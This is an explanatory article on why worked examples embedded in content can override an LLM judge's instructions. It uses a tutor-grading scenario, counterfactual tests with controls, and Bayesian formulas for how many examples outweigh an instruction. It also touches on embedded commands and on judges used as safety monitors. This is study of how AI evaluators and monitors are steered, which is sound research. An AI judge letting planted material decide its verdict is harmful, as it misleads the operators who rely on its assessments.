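# Why demonstrations embedded in data can override an LLM judge's instructions

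## What an LLM judge is told to do and what it is given to read

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads a piece of text and evaluates it with a score, a label, or a choice between several candidates. Companies use LLM judges to test chatbots, researchers try them out on exam scripts, and developers run them as monitors, which flag output from another AI system that looks unsafe. The judge's operator, the person or company that sets it up, writes the instructions. The text being judged usually comes from someone else and can contain almost anything, including worked examples of judging, such as answers with a mark beside each. The judge may pick up the rule behind these examples and apply it instead of the operator's rule, even if nobody intended it to.

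### One row of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. An LLM judge produces its "yes" or "no" in the same way as any other word.

Two stages of training shape those probabilities. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the network, to raise the probability of each token given the ones before it, p(t_k | t_1, …, t_{k−1}). *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) explains that predicting text well does not guarantee that a model will do what a user asks. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable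 responses, sometimes with human feedback as well. They hope the model will then follow instructions that were not in its training data.

Pretraining also teaches models to continue patterns. In a page of solved exercises, the most likely next answer is the one that fits the pattern of the earlier answers. By learning to predict such text, models become able to pick up a task from the prompt alone, without any change to their weights. This ability is called in-context learning, and an input shown together with its output is called a demonstration. Instruction tuning comes after pretraining and does not remove this ability.

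Tokens influence one another inside the network through attention, which Bilinski, Goldwasser and Ali (2026) describe as a mechanism for weighing the relevance of different parts of the input. At each layer, the network holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and computes three more from it: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i places on an earlier token j is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the length of the key vectors. The weights add up to one, and token i takes in the average of the values under those weights. When the judge is about to produce its verdict, the last token can therefore draw on the instructions, the text to be assessed and a mark written pages earlier, all through the same formula. The formula has no term for who wrote token j, so the network can treat the operator's words differently from a stranger's only if the vectors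 already reflect that difference.

Chat software shows a conversation as separate messages, each with a sender, but the model receives them as one sequence. The software joins the messages and inserts role tags, special tokens meant to mark each stretch of the prompt as system, user, assistant or tool text. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* states, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". The guide compares two chat models that were trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B, but use different tags, which shows that the tags are a convention each model learns in later training. It also warns that if the prompt lacks the tag for the start of the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

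In the format that OpenAI (2025) published in August for its open-weight gpt-oss models, token 200006 opens each message, a header names one of five roles, and token 200008 separates the header from the content. According to the documentation, system messages take priority in a conflict, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. But a model follows this ranking only to the extent that training has taught it to, because no separate program removes low-ranking text before it can affect the answer. Researchers can study how well models keep track of roles by examining their internals. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), for instance, trains classifiers on identical text under different tags to detect which role a model assigns to it.

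### A function with two arguments

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey that reviews 45 studies, define a judge as a function:

R = P_θ(X_n, C)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and R for the result. X_n is the inspected content, the set of n text samples the judge should assess. This content should inform the verdict without defining the task. With one sample the judge gives an absolute score, with two it compares them, and with more it ranks them. C is the evaluation context, which may include instructions, criteria, demonstrations, a prompt template and earlier turns of the exchange. The instructions, criteria and demonstrations in C make up the task specification, which the operator uses to tell the judge what to assess and how.

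To reach a verdict on a single text x, the judge gives each possible answer y a score S_θ(y | x, C), where C is the context, and returns the answer with the highest score. The formula lists x and C as separate arguments, but Al Masoud and colleagues note that the model computes the score over the input and the context joined together, which is a single row of tokens.

Developers put demonstrations in C on purpose. LangChain's LangSmith, which lets developers run LLM judges on their own applications, collects cases in which a human reviewer corrected the judge. It automatically inserts these into later prompts, five by default, with the corrected score and the reviewer's explanation. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a cheaper method in which the judge first scores one answer to a different question from the same category. That answer and its score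 then go into the prompt for every candidate, to keep the scoring scale consistent.

*NeuralNexus at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a competition on evaluating AI tutors, reproduces a prompt for judging whether a tutor's response identifies a mistake in the student's reasoning. The allowed answers are "Yes", "To some extent" and "No". The instructions come first, followed by the meaning of the labels, a block of examples, the conversation, and the response to judge. Only headings separate the examples from the conversation.

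The simplest fix, training a judge to ignore all examples, would therefore break a tool that operators rely on. Operators need a judge that learns from the examples in C without learning its task from the examples in x, even though the two may look exactly alike.

### The polite tutor

Suppose a school uses an AI tutor for mathematics and wants a judge to check it. The judge's instruction is to say whether the tutor's last reply is factually correct, yes or no. The inspected content is a transcript that a teacher had earlier reviewed for politeness. The teacher wrote "yes" beside each polite reply and "no" beside each curt one, and the marks are still in the file with no explanation. The last reply is unmarked. In it, the tutor warmly congratulates a student for incorrectly answering that one third plus one third is two sixths.

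The sum is two thirds, so the instructed rule gives "no", but the demonstrated rule, the one behind the teacher's marks, gives "yes" because the reply is polite. Evaluators of tutors already distinguish manner from substance. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) has one scale for whether the tutor recognises a student's mistake and another for the tone of the correction. On a calibration set of 180 tutor turns, its LLM judge's alignment with human annotators was 0.94 for mistakes and 1.00 for tone. A judge that answers "yes" to the two sixths may therefore still be able to tell a kind reply from a correct one.

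Politeness and correctness must vary independently across the earlier replies. If every polite reply were right and every curt one wrong, the marks would fit both rules, and a judge could read them as a record of correctness. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) calls this task ambiguity, where more than one task is consistent with the instructions or the labelled examples. Eight earlier replies avoid this if two are polite and right, two polite and wrong, two curt and right, and two curt and wrong. Marks for politeness and marks for correctness then disagree on four of the eight. Both sets of marks have four "yes" and four "no", so switching from one set to the other gives no advantage to a judge that merely repeats the more common mark.

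### Testing for override

An override occurs when the judge applies the rule implied by demonstrations in the content it inspects instead of the rule in its instructions. One wrong "yes" does not establish an override, because the judge may be bad at fractions or biased toward polite text. Either would be part of its prior belief, meaning the answer its training inclines it to give before it reads the instructions or the content.

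The way to find out is a counterfactual test. The experimenter keeps the instructions and the assessed item exactly as they are, changes only the rule behind the embedded labels, and looks at whether the verdict follows. Write I for the instructions, x for the last reply, and E_r for the eight earlier replies with marks according to rule r. The quantity of interest is

Δ = p("yes" | I, x, E_politeness) − p("yes" | I, x, E_correctness).

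The instructions concern only the last reply, and the marks on other replies don't change the sum of one third and one third. A judge that follows its instructions should therefore have a Δ near zero. A large Δ means that the marks are influencing the verdict, and an override in the strict sense occurs when the verdict itself reverses. *Context Over Content* (2026) applies the same logic to a different influence. The experiment holds 1,520 responses constant and varies one sentence in the judge's system prompt about the verdict's consequences, so any shift must come from that sentence.

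Even a large Δ needs controls, because the marks in E_correctness help the judge. They give it four extra reminders of the right rule, in the places where the two sets disagree, so comparing E_politeness only with E_correctness can overstate the harm. Two more runs control for this, one without any marks and one with the marks shuffled, both with the same instructions and the same last reply.

| Marks on the earlier replies | Instructed rule gives | Rule in the marks gives | What a "yes" would suggest |
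|---|---|---|---|
| Follow politeness | no | yes | Override, provided the other rows come out "no" |
| Removed | no | nothing | A prior belief, or a pull from the replies themselves |
| Shuffled | no | nothing | An effect of having marks there at all |
| Follow correctness | no | no | Trouble with the sum or with the long transcript |

To use invented figures, a judge that answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time when the marks follow politeness, and 5 to 15 per cent of the time in the other three rows, is taking its rule from the marks. If it answers "yes" 70 to 80 per cent of the time in all four rows, it is wrongly accepting 2/6 as the sum of 1/3 and 1/3, and the teacher's marks have little effect on its answer.

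The experimenter should average the shuffled row over many shuffles. Four marks of "yes" can fall on eight replies in 70 ways, including the politeness rule itself and its exact reverse, so a single shuffle can land near either by chance. Running the whole set on a second item also helps. This item should be a reply that is curt but correct, so that the instructed rule gives "yes" and the rule behind the teacher's marks gives "no". A judge with a general leaning towards "yes" will seem to have had its instructions overridden on the polite reply but will seem obedient on the curt one, whereas a judge that has adopted the politeness rule will get both wrong.

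*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that shows what such controls are useful for, though it did not involve judges. The researchers told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model of an older generation, to interpret one word as if it were another, and then had it complete a sentence. Across 870 ordered pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the word that fit the new meaning from 0 to 59 per cent, and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18 to 2 per cent. They then placed one sentence between the instruction and the question. A sentence that used the words as instructed changed almost nothing, but one that used them the opposite way reversed the model's preference.

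Two of Goworek and Dubossarsky's comparisons apply directly to the tutor. The sentence had almost no effect when the prompt contained no instruction, so its effect depended on how it related to the instruction, and testing it alone would have made it look harmless. An ordinary sentence that used a word in its usual sense and implied no new rule could also undo the instruction. The tutor's run without marks must therefore still contain the eight replies, because deleting them too would hide any effect of unmarked text. Goworek and Dubossarsky also found that a word became more likely just because it had appeared earlier in the prompt, and they removed this effect by subtracting a matched run without the sentence. The shuffled marks control for the same effect on "yes" and "no".

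### Other ways for a text to move a verdict

Inspected content can lead a judge astray without any change of rule, and because the remedies differ it is worth keeping the cases apart.

The best known is the embedded command, a passage in the content that tells the model what to do or what to answer. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a spam classifier that receives an advertising comment containing a line meant for language models. The comment is still spam, so the classifier should still answer YES. The *Model Spec* gives quoted text, files and tool outputs no authority by default, and it requires models to treat any instructions inside them as information. This rule doesn't cover the teacher's marks, because they contain no instructions. A judge that treats the marks as information may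 still go wrong by using them as information about what its task is. A filter that searches documents for commands would find nothing in the transcript. The test also distinguishes commands from marks, because a command that names an answer names the same one whichever rule the experimenter puts behind the marks.

False evidence about the item is different again. Suppose the transcript quotes a misprinted textbook that gives one third plus one third as two sixths. A judge that accepts this and answers "yes" has been misinformed, but it is still assessing whether the reply is correct. Operators want some openness of this kind, since a judge that ignored evidence in its documents would be of little use. The misprint also affects only verdicts about thirds and sixths. If the next reply is polite but gives the wrong date for a battle, the misprint will not affect the verdict, while a politeness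 rule will. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for safety judges, measuring sensitivity to new information separately from steerability towards a new definition of what is safe.

Finally, a judge's rating can drift towards a number it has seen. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that seven out of eight judges gave lower ratings when shown notes with a randomly drawn earlier score, although the text and rubric stayed the same. A single score attached to the text being assessed doesn't demonstrate a rule, because there is no second case to compare it with. If the teacher's marks worked in this way, simply through repetition of the word "yes", shuffling them would not remove the effect.

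A long document from the open internet may well contain several of these at once. Developers must also account for people who plant such material deliberately, but the definition of override does not require intent, and the teacher did not intend to override anything.

### Marking guides and vague instructions

In the tutor example, the operator's intent is clear, and the marks clearly should not change it. Two harder cases show what the definition leaves out.

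Suppose first that the document is a marking guide, with criteria and a set of graded sample answers. If the operator tells the judge to grade a new answer by the attached guide, the verdict should change when the grades in the guide change. The counterfactual test will then give a large Δ even though the judge is working correctly. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading for law exams, recommends a similar arrangement, in which an expert writes the standard in a rubric separate from the student's script and the model checks the script against it. OpenAI also allows for this through delegated authority, which means that an instruction in plain text can give quoted material full or partial authority. In its example, a shop's assistant receives a customer's preferences with permission to follow them only in matters of style. The customer asks for a certain closing phrase and any shipping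 discount he wants. The assistant should use the phrase and refuse the discount.

If the operator instead asks whether the guide's arithmetic is right, the judge's task is to assess the guide itself. If the judge starts grading by the guide's criteria, the guide has overridden the operator's instruction. That instruction determines whether the guide and its specimen grades are part of the task specification or only content to inspect.

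The test detects whether a verdict depends on the embedded labels, but the experimenter also has to check the instructions to decide whether that dependence is a fault. It is an override only if the instructions, read fairly, require the same verdict whatever the labels are. When a guide has partial authority, the experimenter has to change the labels that bear on the part the operator kept for himself, as the shop did with its discounts. The test in its present form does not apply if the operator wants to know whether the specimen grades are themselves fair, because changing the grades changes the item being judged.

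If the school provides no guide and asks only whether the tutor's last reply is "good", the instruction is vague. Both politeness and getting the sum right could reasonably count. A new colleague given this request and the marked transcript would probably look at the marks to find out what the school meant. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) argues that agents should resolve such ambiguity by combining instructions with examples, and found that sufficiently large models trained with human feedback could match or beat its human participants at this. OpenAI also clarifies its own rules with examples, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says these short sample exchanges show how a principle applies near a difficult boundary.

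Those examples come from the author of the rule, though, and the teacher's marks do not. The *Model Spec* pulls in two directions here. OpenAI wants a model to consider the intent behind an instruction and the context in which someone gave it, and also wants it not to let lower-ranking content influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. When a quoted transcript is the only clue to what "good" means, a model can hardly do both. (In any case OpenAI presents the document as partly a description of its models and partly a target for them, and does not claim that they already follow it perfectly.)

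"Override" should refer only to cases in which the instruction settles the verdict. One way to check is to show several people the instruction and the last reply, without the marks. If they agree on an answer and the judge gives a different one to match the marks, the marks have overridden the instruction. If they disagree, the judge has filled a gap in the instruction, perhaps in a way the school would regret, and the instruction needs to be improved. "Factually correct" passes this check for the two sixths, but "good" does not. "Correct" alone might go either way, because some teachers would count a discouraging reply as an incorrect way to teach.

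People have to decide whether an instruction is clear, because the model's behaviour cannot serve as the measure. Goworek and Dubossarsky gave their model an instruction about as explicit as an instruction can be, and one later sentence was enough to reverse it. They compare this to the way a listener revises "put the kettle on" after hearing the speaker ask whether there is any orange juice left. That revision is sensible in conversation, but the operator of a judge has asked for a verdict by a rule that stays the same whatever the document later mentions.

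## Examples as evidence about which task to perform

The leading explanation for why a judge would follow the teacher's marks, which contain no instruction, is that everything in a prompt serves as evidence about which task to perform. During pretraining, a model is trained on many kinds of document, and to predict them well it must infer from the opening lines which kind it is reading. A transcript in which every polite reply is marked "yes" looks like a record of politeness. Each further mark makes that reading more probable, and at some point the marks may outweigh the instruction.

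Researchers call this account Bayesian because it rests on Bayes' rule. The rule updates the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

### A weighted average over tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, were the first to work the account out mathematically. They assume that every document has a latent concept θ, a hidden property that shapes the whole text. In short biographies, for instance, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model that has learned to predict such documents answers a prompt with

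p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt) dθ.

The model averages the predictions from all the concepts, weighting each concept by its probability given the prompt. In Xie and colleagues' example, the prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, put the highest probability on "Polish". A concept in which names are followed by professions would favor a different word, but it gets little weight because the first two sentences give nationalities.

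A concept's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the examples. Let θ* be the concept that produced the examples and θ any other concept. After n examples, the likelihood of θ relative to θ* is exp(n · r_n), where r_n is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r_n converges to a negative number for every other concept, their weights shrink exponentially, and the weighted average of the concepts' predictions approaches the prediction of θ*.

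Unlike real biographies, though, a prompt made of separate examples jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these jumps add noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions still approach the best possible as the number of examples goes to infinity. Their proof assumes that θ* is among the concepts in the pretraining data, and that it differs from every other concept within an example by more than the error from these jumps.

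They tested the idea on GINC, a small synthetic dataset whose documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes with unobserved states). After training on GINC, both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned from examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and the ability depended on the latent concepts in the data. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes how later theorists relaxed the assumptions. One result it covers bounds the error by log(K)/τ, where K is the number of components in the mixture and τ is the length of the context. If that is right, a model with many more candidate tasks needs only a little more text to choose among them.

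This mathematics doesn't include instructions, but a Stanford AI Lab blog post on the theory suggests treating a task description as an explicit observation of the latent concept, which makes it evidence, just as the examples are. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar position. It counts any use of earlier context to improve later predictions as in-context learning, so following an instruction, playing a role and copying the pattern of examples all lie on one spectrum. Even models without instruction tuning respond to a request to translate English into French.

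The operator's instruction and the teacher's marks are therefore both evidence to the judge about which task to perform. The instruction may be very strong evidence, but its strength is finite, and it appears only once.

### Deriving the crossover point

How many examples does it take? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first released in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, give a formula. They consider two concepts, c, which the examples demonstrate, and its alternative c′. For a judge, c is the demonstrated rule (politeness) and c′ the instructed rule (correctness). Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum:

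log odds = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(examples | c) / p(examples | c′)].

The first term, b, is a constant. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, it reflects what training has inclined the model to do. In a judge, it would also reflect the instruction, so a clear instruction would make b strongly negative.

For the second term they borrow an assumption from research on how people learn rules, namely that a rule's log-likelihood falls in proportion to the number of labels that contradict it. If all N examples fit c and contradict c′, the evidence for c grows in proportion to N. Language models seem to gain less from each new example than from the last, however. Earlier studies found that a model's surprise at the nth example falls towards a floor as A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Adding these amounts from the first example to the Nth gives roughly A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), for α below 1. With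 γ = A/(1−α), the result is

log odds = b + γN^(1−α),

and the probability that the model follows the demonstrated rule is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). (One printed line of the derivation has a minus sign that would make this probability fall as examples accumulate. The cause seems to be a second convention for the sigmoid function, which the paper's appendix uses, and the final formula has the right sign.)

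The crossover point is the number of examples at which the two rules are equally probable. The log odds are then zero, which gives

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, values invented for convenience, the demonstrated rule has a probability of about 0.02 without examples. At 4 examples the log odds are −4 + 2 = −2, and the probability is 0.12. At 16 examples it is 0.5, and at 36 it is 0.88. Each example adds less to the log odds than the one before, from 1 for the first to only about 0.13 for the sixteenth. The verdict still changes quite sharply, because a given change in log odds shifts the probability most near 0.5. An operator who tried the judge on transcripts with four marks would see little wrong.

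In this formula, doubling the instruction's strength from b = −4 to b = −8 moves the crossover from 16 examples to 64. But for any finite b, enough examples will still overcome the instruction.

The count assumes that the two rules disagree on every example, but in the tutor's transcript they disagree on only half of the replies. Under Bigelow and colleagues' likelihood, this halves the evidence and moves the crossover in the worked example from 16 replies to 64.

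### How well the curve fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each set based on a persona the model does not normally adopt, such as a narcissist. Each question asked whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model could not match the persona by always giving the same answer. The prompts contained up to 128 answered questions.

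In the same experiments, they also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations to push it towards or away from the persona. Steering with strength m adds a·m to the log odds, which shifts the crossover. They fitted a, b, γ and α to part of the data and predicted the rest. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on average across the five sets. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97.

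The pattern held for other models and for another task. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 on Gemma-2-9B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B had a correlation of 0.98 for behaviour and began to match the persona sooner, after only a few examples. A task without personas, in which the examples gave financial news the wrong sentiment labels, had a correlation of 0.96 but needed substantially more examples.

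These figures support the shape of the curve but are weaker evidence about judges. The examples were formatted as earlier chat turns in which the model itself had given the answers, whereas a teacher's marks sit inside a document. The model had no instructions to answer otherwise, so b measured a tendency from training. The researchers also fitted averages over many prompts, but an operator cares about the verdict on a particular transcript.

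A good fit also does not prove that a model performs Bayesian inference, because other S-shaped curves look much the same. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared several curves. Its Bayesian law also averages over tasks, and for two tasks the log odds are b plus a constant times the number of examples, which is Bigelow and colleagues' formula with α = 0. On small models trained on GINC, a plain logistic curve fitted the complete data slightly better than the Bayesian law, with a normalised error of 0.027 against 0.028. When the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5 per cent of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law did best, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best, a power law.

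Another advantage of the Bayesian law is that its parameters are interpretable. On GINC the fitted priors were roughly uniform, as expected, because Arora and colleagues had drawn the training documents uniformly from five processes. The models learned faster from longer examples, which carry more information. When they fine-tuned the small models to favour one process, modest amounts of training changed the priors strongly but did not affect the models' knowledge of the other processes. Similarly, a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning showed that the tuning made unwanted behaviour less probable at the start, but examples could still bring it back.

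In the formula, that training changes b but not γ. If instruction-following in judges works the same way, strengthening it would delay the crossover but not prevent it.

### One instruction against many examples

In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (October 2026), Tong, Zeng and Zhang present a mathematical theory that includes the prompt's instruction. They ask when examples can make up for an instruction that does not match the intended task. In one of their cases, a user of Indian English writes "revert" to mean "reply", but the model has mostly seen the word in code, where it means "undo".

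For a prompt z with one instruction i, N examples and a query, the probability under task t is

p(z | t) = p(i | t) · p(x_query | t) · Π p(x_n, y_n | t),

where the product runs over the examples. The instruction supplies one factor and the examples supply N. If the examples can tell the tasks apart, the model's error is at most βe^(−kN) + ε, where k measures how much each example reveals about the task, β collects everything that does not grow with N, and ε is the gap between the real model and the ideal Bayesian one. The instruction sits in β. Copying the same instruction beside every example adds nothing, because the copies are not independent observations.

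An instruction that never accompanied the intended task in pretraining has a probability of zero under that task, and Bayes' rule then gives no answer. Tong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that scores extend smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, though the pretraining data do not determine the extended values. Under this assumption, a consistent mismatch, in which one odd instruction governs the whole prompt, adds a fixed penalty that the examples eventually outweigh. A varying mismatch, in which each example has a different odd instruction, adds a new penalty with every example. More examples then help only if their evidence grows faster than the total penalty, which the theory does not guarantee.

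To test the difference, Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from 2025, between 1 and 50 worked sums and the same three-digit addition to complete each time. In one version, every example used a multiplication sign but gave the sum as its answer. In another, the sign varied among multiplication, division and subtraction. They measured how much each added example changed the log probability of the correct digits. When the sign was always multiplication, the changes were large at first and then shrank as the model settled on addition. When the sign varied, the changes stayed irregular, with large jumps even late in the series. The result agrees with the theory, but the test used only one sum and one model.

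In the setting Tong and colleagues consider, the examples show what the user wants and the instruction is misleading, so it is desirable for the examples to override it. The same mathematics applies to a judge, but there the instruction shows what the operator wants and the examples are misleading. The operator states one rule once, while the teacher's marks follow another throughout the transcript. The factorisation predicts that the marks will override the instruction if the transcript is long enough, and that pasting the instruction in several times will not help.

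Some transcripts would be more dangerous than others because their examples do more to identify a single rule. If the examples pair Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, the rule could be "capital" or "largest city". Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out "capital". On a task that linked countries to sports, Qwen3-235B-A22B reached an accuracy of 0.60 with eight examples that fit only one rule, and 0.20 with eight ambiguous ones. A teacher who marks one rude but correct reply "no" therefore gives stronger evidence that politeness is the criterion than a teacher who marks ten polite, correct replies "yes".

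### Whether models really infer the task

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, answer their title's question with a no. If the order of some observations carries no information, a Bayesian learner must give the same prediction whatever order they come in. It must also satisfy the martingale property:

p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) for every k.

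Given the same data, a Bayesian learner's forecast for the next observation must equal its forecast for one much further on. If a model generates the observations in between and its forecast shifts on average, it has learned from observations it made up. Falck and colleagues tested this in three experiments on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using synthetic data whose source they knew exactly. The property could hold over short runs, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

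Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference and measure how far the models depart from it. Their measure is the number of extra bits needed to encode the data using the model's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones. Encoding a fair coin toss takes one bit. After 256 observations of a two-valued sequence, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B, once the researchers had blended in 1 per cent uniform guessing. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the frequencies observed so far, especially when there were few observations.

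In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of synthetic data. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then steadied. Kim and colleagues point out that steady averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not establish it. The result is therefore only a partial reply to Falck and colleagues.

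Both replies concern probabilities that researchers read off the model's next token. In an October study, *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) instead had models state their beliefs explicitly. In one environment, the model had to identify an invented protein from experimental results, and the prompt supplied the prior and all the probabilities needed. Five open models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B, updated badly when they had to answer immediately. The three that supported reasoning came close to the exact answer when it was switched on. On a harder version with no closed-form solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the Bayesian ideal when it could run code.

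A judge that reasons before its verdict may therefore apply Bayes' rule much better than one that answers in a single token. But Filbry and colleagues gave their models the hypotheses and the likelihoods, whereas nobody tells a judge how likely it is that a teacher's marks concern its own task. The judge can therefore calculate correctly from a wrong assumption and still reach a wrong verdict.

The evidence looks mixed overall. *Position* (2026), which argues that systems of AI agents should be consistent with Bayes' rule, attributes the conflicting results to varied pretraining data and prompt design, and suggests that Bayesian behaviour need not hold in every regime. De Wynter (2025) is more sceptical in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*. After a large set of experiments, he concludes that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning, but that models deduce patterns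 from regularities in the prompt and generalise poorly to unseen tasks.

The explanation of override does not depend on much of this dispute, because a judge that merely extends regularities would follow the teacher's marks as readily as one that infers a task. The crossover argument requires that consistent examples keep adding weight and that the instruction's weight stays fixed. The fitted curves support the first of these claims. Order effects still matter for measurement, because if a mark's position affects its influence, N alone does not determine the verdict. An experimenter should therefore vary the order of the marked replies as well as their number.

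### Why random labels often do little harm

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. If examples work by showing which rule links inputs to labels, scrambling the labels should make the examples useless. They replaced the correct labels in 16 examples with random ones and tested six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 datasets. Performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases, and usually stayed well above performance without examples. It often fell more, by 3 to 16 points, when they replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences. It also often fell more when they replaced the label words with random English words, by 5 to 16 points if the model had to produce the label directly.

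The Stanford AI Lab post gives a Bayesian explanation for why a teacher's marks could change a judge's rule even though labels seem to matter so little. The link between input and label is only one source of evidence about the task. The kind of text, the set of possible labels and the layout also provide evidence, which may be enough for a familiar task like sentiment analysis. Random labels remove the evidence from the link between input and label and add some noise.

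Random labels also don't favour one rule over another. In Bigelow and colleagues' likelihood, labels that contradict two rules equally often leave the odds between them unchanged. The teacher's marks follow politeness, so they never contradict that rule but repeatedly contradict the other. Shuffled marks should therefore influence the judge much less.

This reply does not explain every result. Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong, which amounts to a consistent opposite rule when there are only two labels, and these examples still helped. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples. The most likely explanation is that the opposite of a familiar rule starts with a very low prior, so 16 examples are too few to reach its crossover. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, where wrong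 sentiment labels were learned slowly. Marking politeness is much more ordinary than marking reversed sentiment, so its crossover should come sooner.

The examples' similarity to the question also matters. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) repeated the comparison with examples chosen to resemble the question, and found that random labels significantly lowered performance on almost all the datasets. The judge's situation is closer to this than to Min and colleagues' randomly chosen examples, because the tutor's earlier replies closely resemble the last one.

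### Whose examples are they?

The formulas so far have no term for where the examples came from, so sixteen marks count the same whether the operator supplied them as guidance or a stranger left them in a file. The rest of this section adds such a term to Bigelow and colleagues' formula in two ways. Both are illustrations that use invented numbers and are not fitted to any model.

The simpler way is a discount. Suppose the judge gives examples inside the inspected content only a fraction λ of their normal weight. Then

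log odds = b + λγN^(1−α), and N* = (−b/λγ)^(1/(1−α)).

With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 as before, halving the weight given to the examples moves the crossover from 16 examples to 64, and cutting it to one tenth moves the crossover to 1,600. This helps with short documents, but a long enough file would still override the instructions.

The other way is to consider where the examples came from. Let ρ be the judge's probability, before it weighs the marks, that the examples bear on its own task. With probability 1 − ρ, they are only content that somebody marked for another purpose. Suppose the marks have the same probability q under this second reading as under the demonstrated rule. This is reasonable, since a teacher who was checking politeness would have produced exactly these marks. If the examples do bear on the task, let D = e^(γN^(1−α)) be the ratio of the marks' probability under the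 demonstrated rule to their probability under the instructed rule.

If the judge's task really is politeness, the marks have probability q on either reading. If its task is correctness, they have probability q/D when they bear on the task and q when they are only content. The likelihood ratio between the two tasks is therefore

q / [ρq/D + (1 − ρ)q] = 1 / [(1 − ρ) + ρ/D].

As examples accumulate, D grows without limit and ρ/D approaches zero, so the ratio rises towards 1/(1 − ρ) but never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.5, even a million marks can at most double the odds. To overcome b = −4, the ratio must exceed e^4 (about 55), which requires ρ above 1 − e^(−4) (about 0.98). Below that value, no number of examples in the document can override the instructions.

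| Examples | No term for source | Discount, λ = 0.5 | Discount, λ = 0.1 | Source, ρ = 0.9 | Source, ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 1,600 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Each entry is the probability that the judge applies the demonstrated rule. Even for a judge that is 90 per cent sure the marks concern its task, this probability levels off at 0.15.

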